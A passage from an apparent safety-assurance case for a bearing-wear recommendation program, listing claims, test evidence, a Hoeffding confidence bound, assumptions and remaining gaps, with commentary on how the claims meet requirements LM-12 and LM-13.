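| Evidence | Sensor error moves the estimate by at most 11 hours anywhere in the domain; the band where it matters makes up 5.5% of the domain |
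| Claim 3: future readings | With 95% confidence, the recommendation is correct and certified for at least 87.3% of readings |
| Evidence | Of 2,000 test readings, 1,800 were correct and certified, 140 were correct but had a counterexample, and 60 were wrong; Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 2.7 points from 90% |
| Assumptions about the sensors | Errors stay within the stated limits; calibration records support this for sensors in working order |
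| Assumptions about the test data | Each reading comes from a different bearing, and the bearings resemble those in service; engineers dismantled each one to establish the right answer |
| Assumptions about the program | The file names the software version and processor; a repeat of the calculations on that processor gave the same recommendations |
| Remaining gaps | Failed sensors, new types of bearing and deliberate tampering; the number of wrong recommendations that were "continue" for a worn bearing |
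| When to repeat the work | After any change to the formula, threshold, sensors, processor or type of bearing |

Claim 2 provides evidence for LM-12 because it addresses sensor noise over the whole domain. Claim 1 adds nothing logically to Claim 2, but it gives the assessor a case to recalculate. Neither claim addresses the adverse conditions in LM-13, so the developer would need to test those, for example with extreme temperatures or a failing sensor.

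Claim 3 assumes that the 2,000 readings are independent. If they came from only 40 bearings, they wouldn't be, and the 87.3% bound wouldn't hold. The last gap in the table matters more for safety than a small increase in that percentage, because a wrong "continue" leaves a worn bearing in the aircraft, which is worse than the time lost to an unnecessary inspection.
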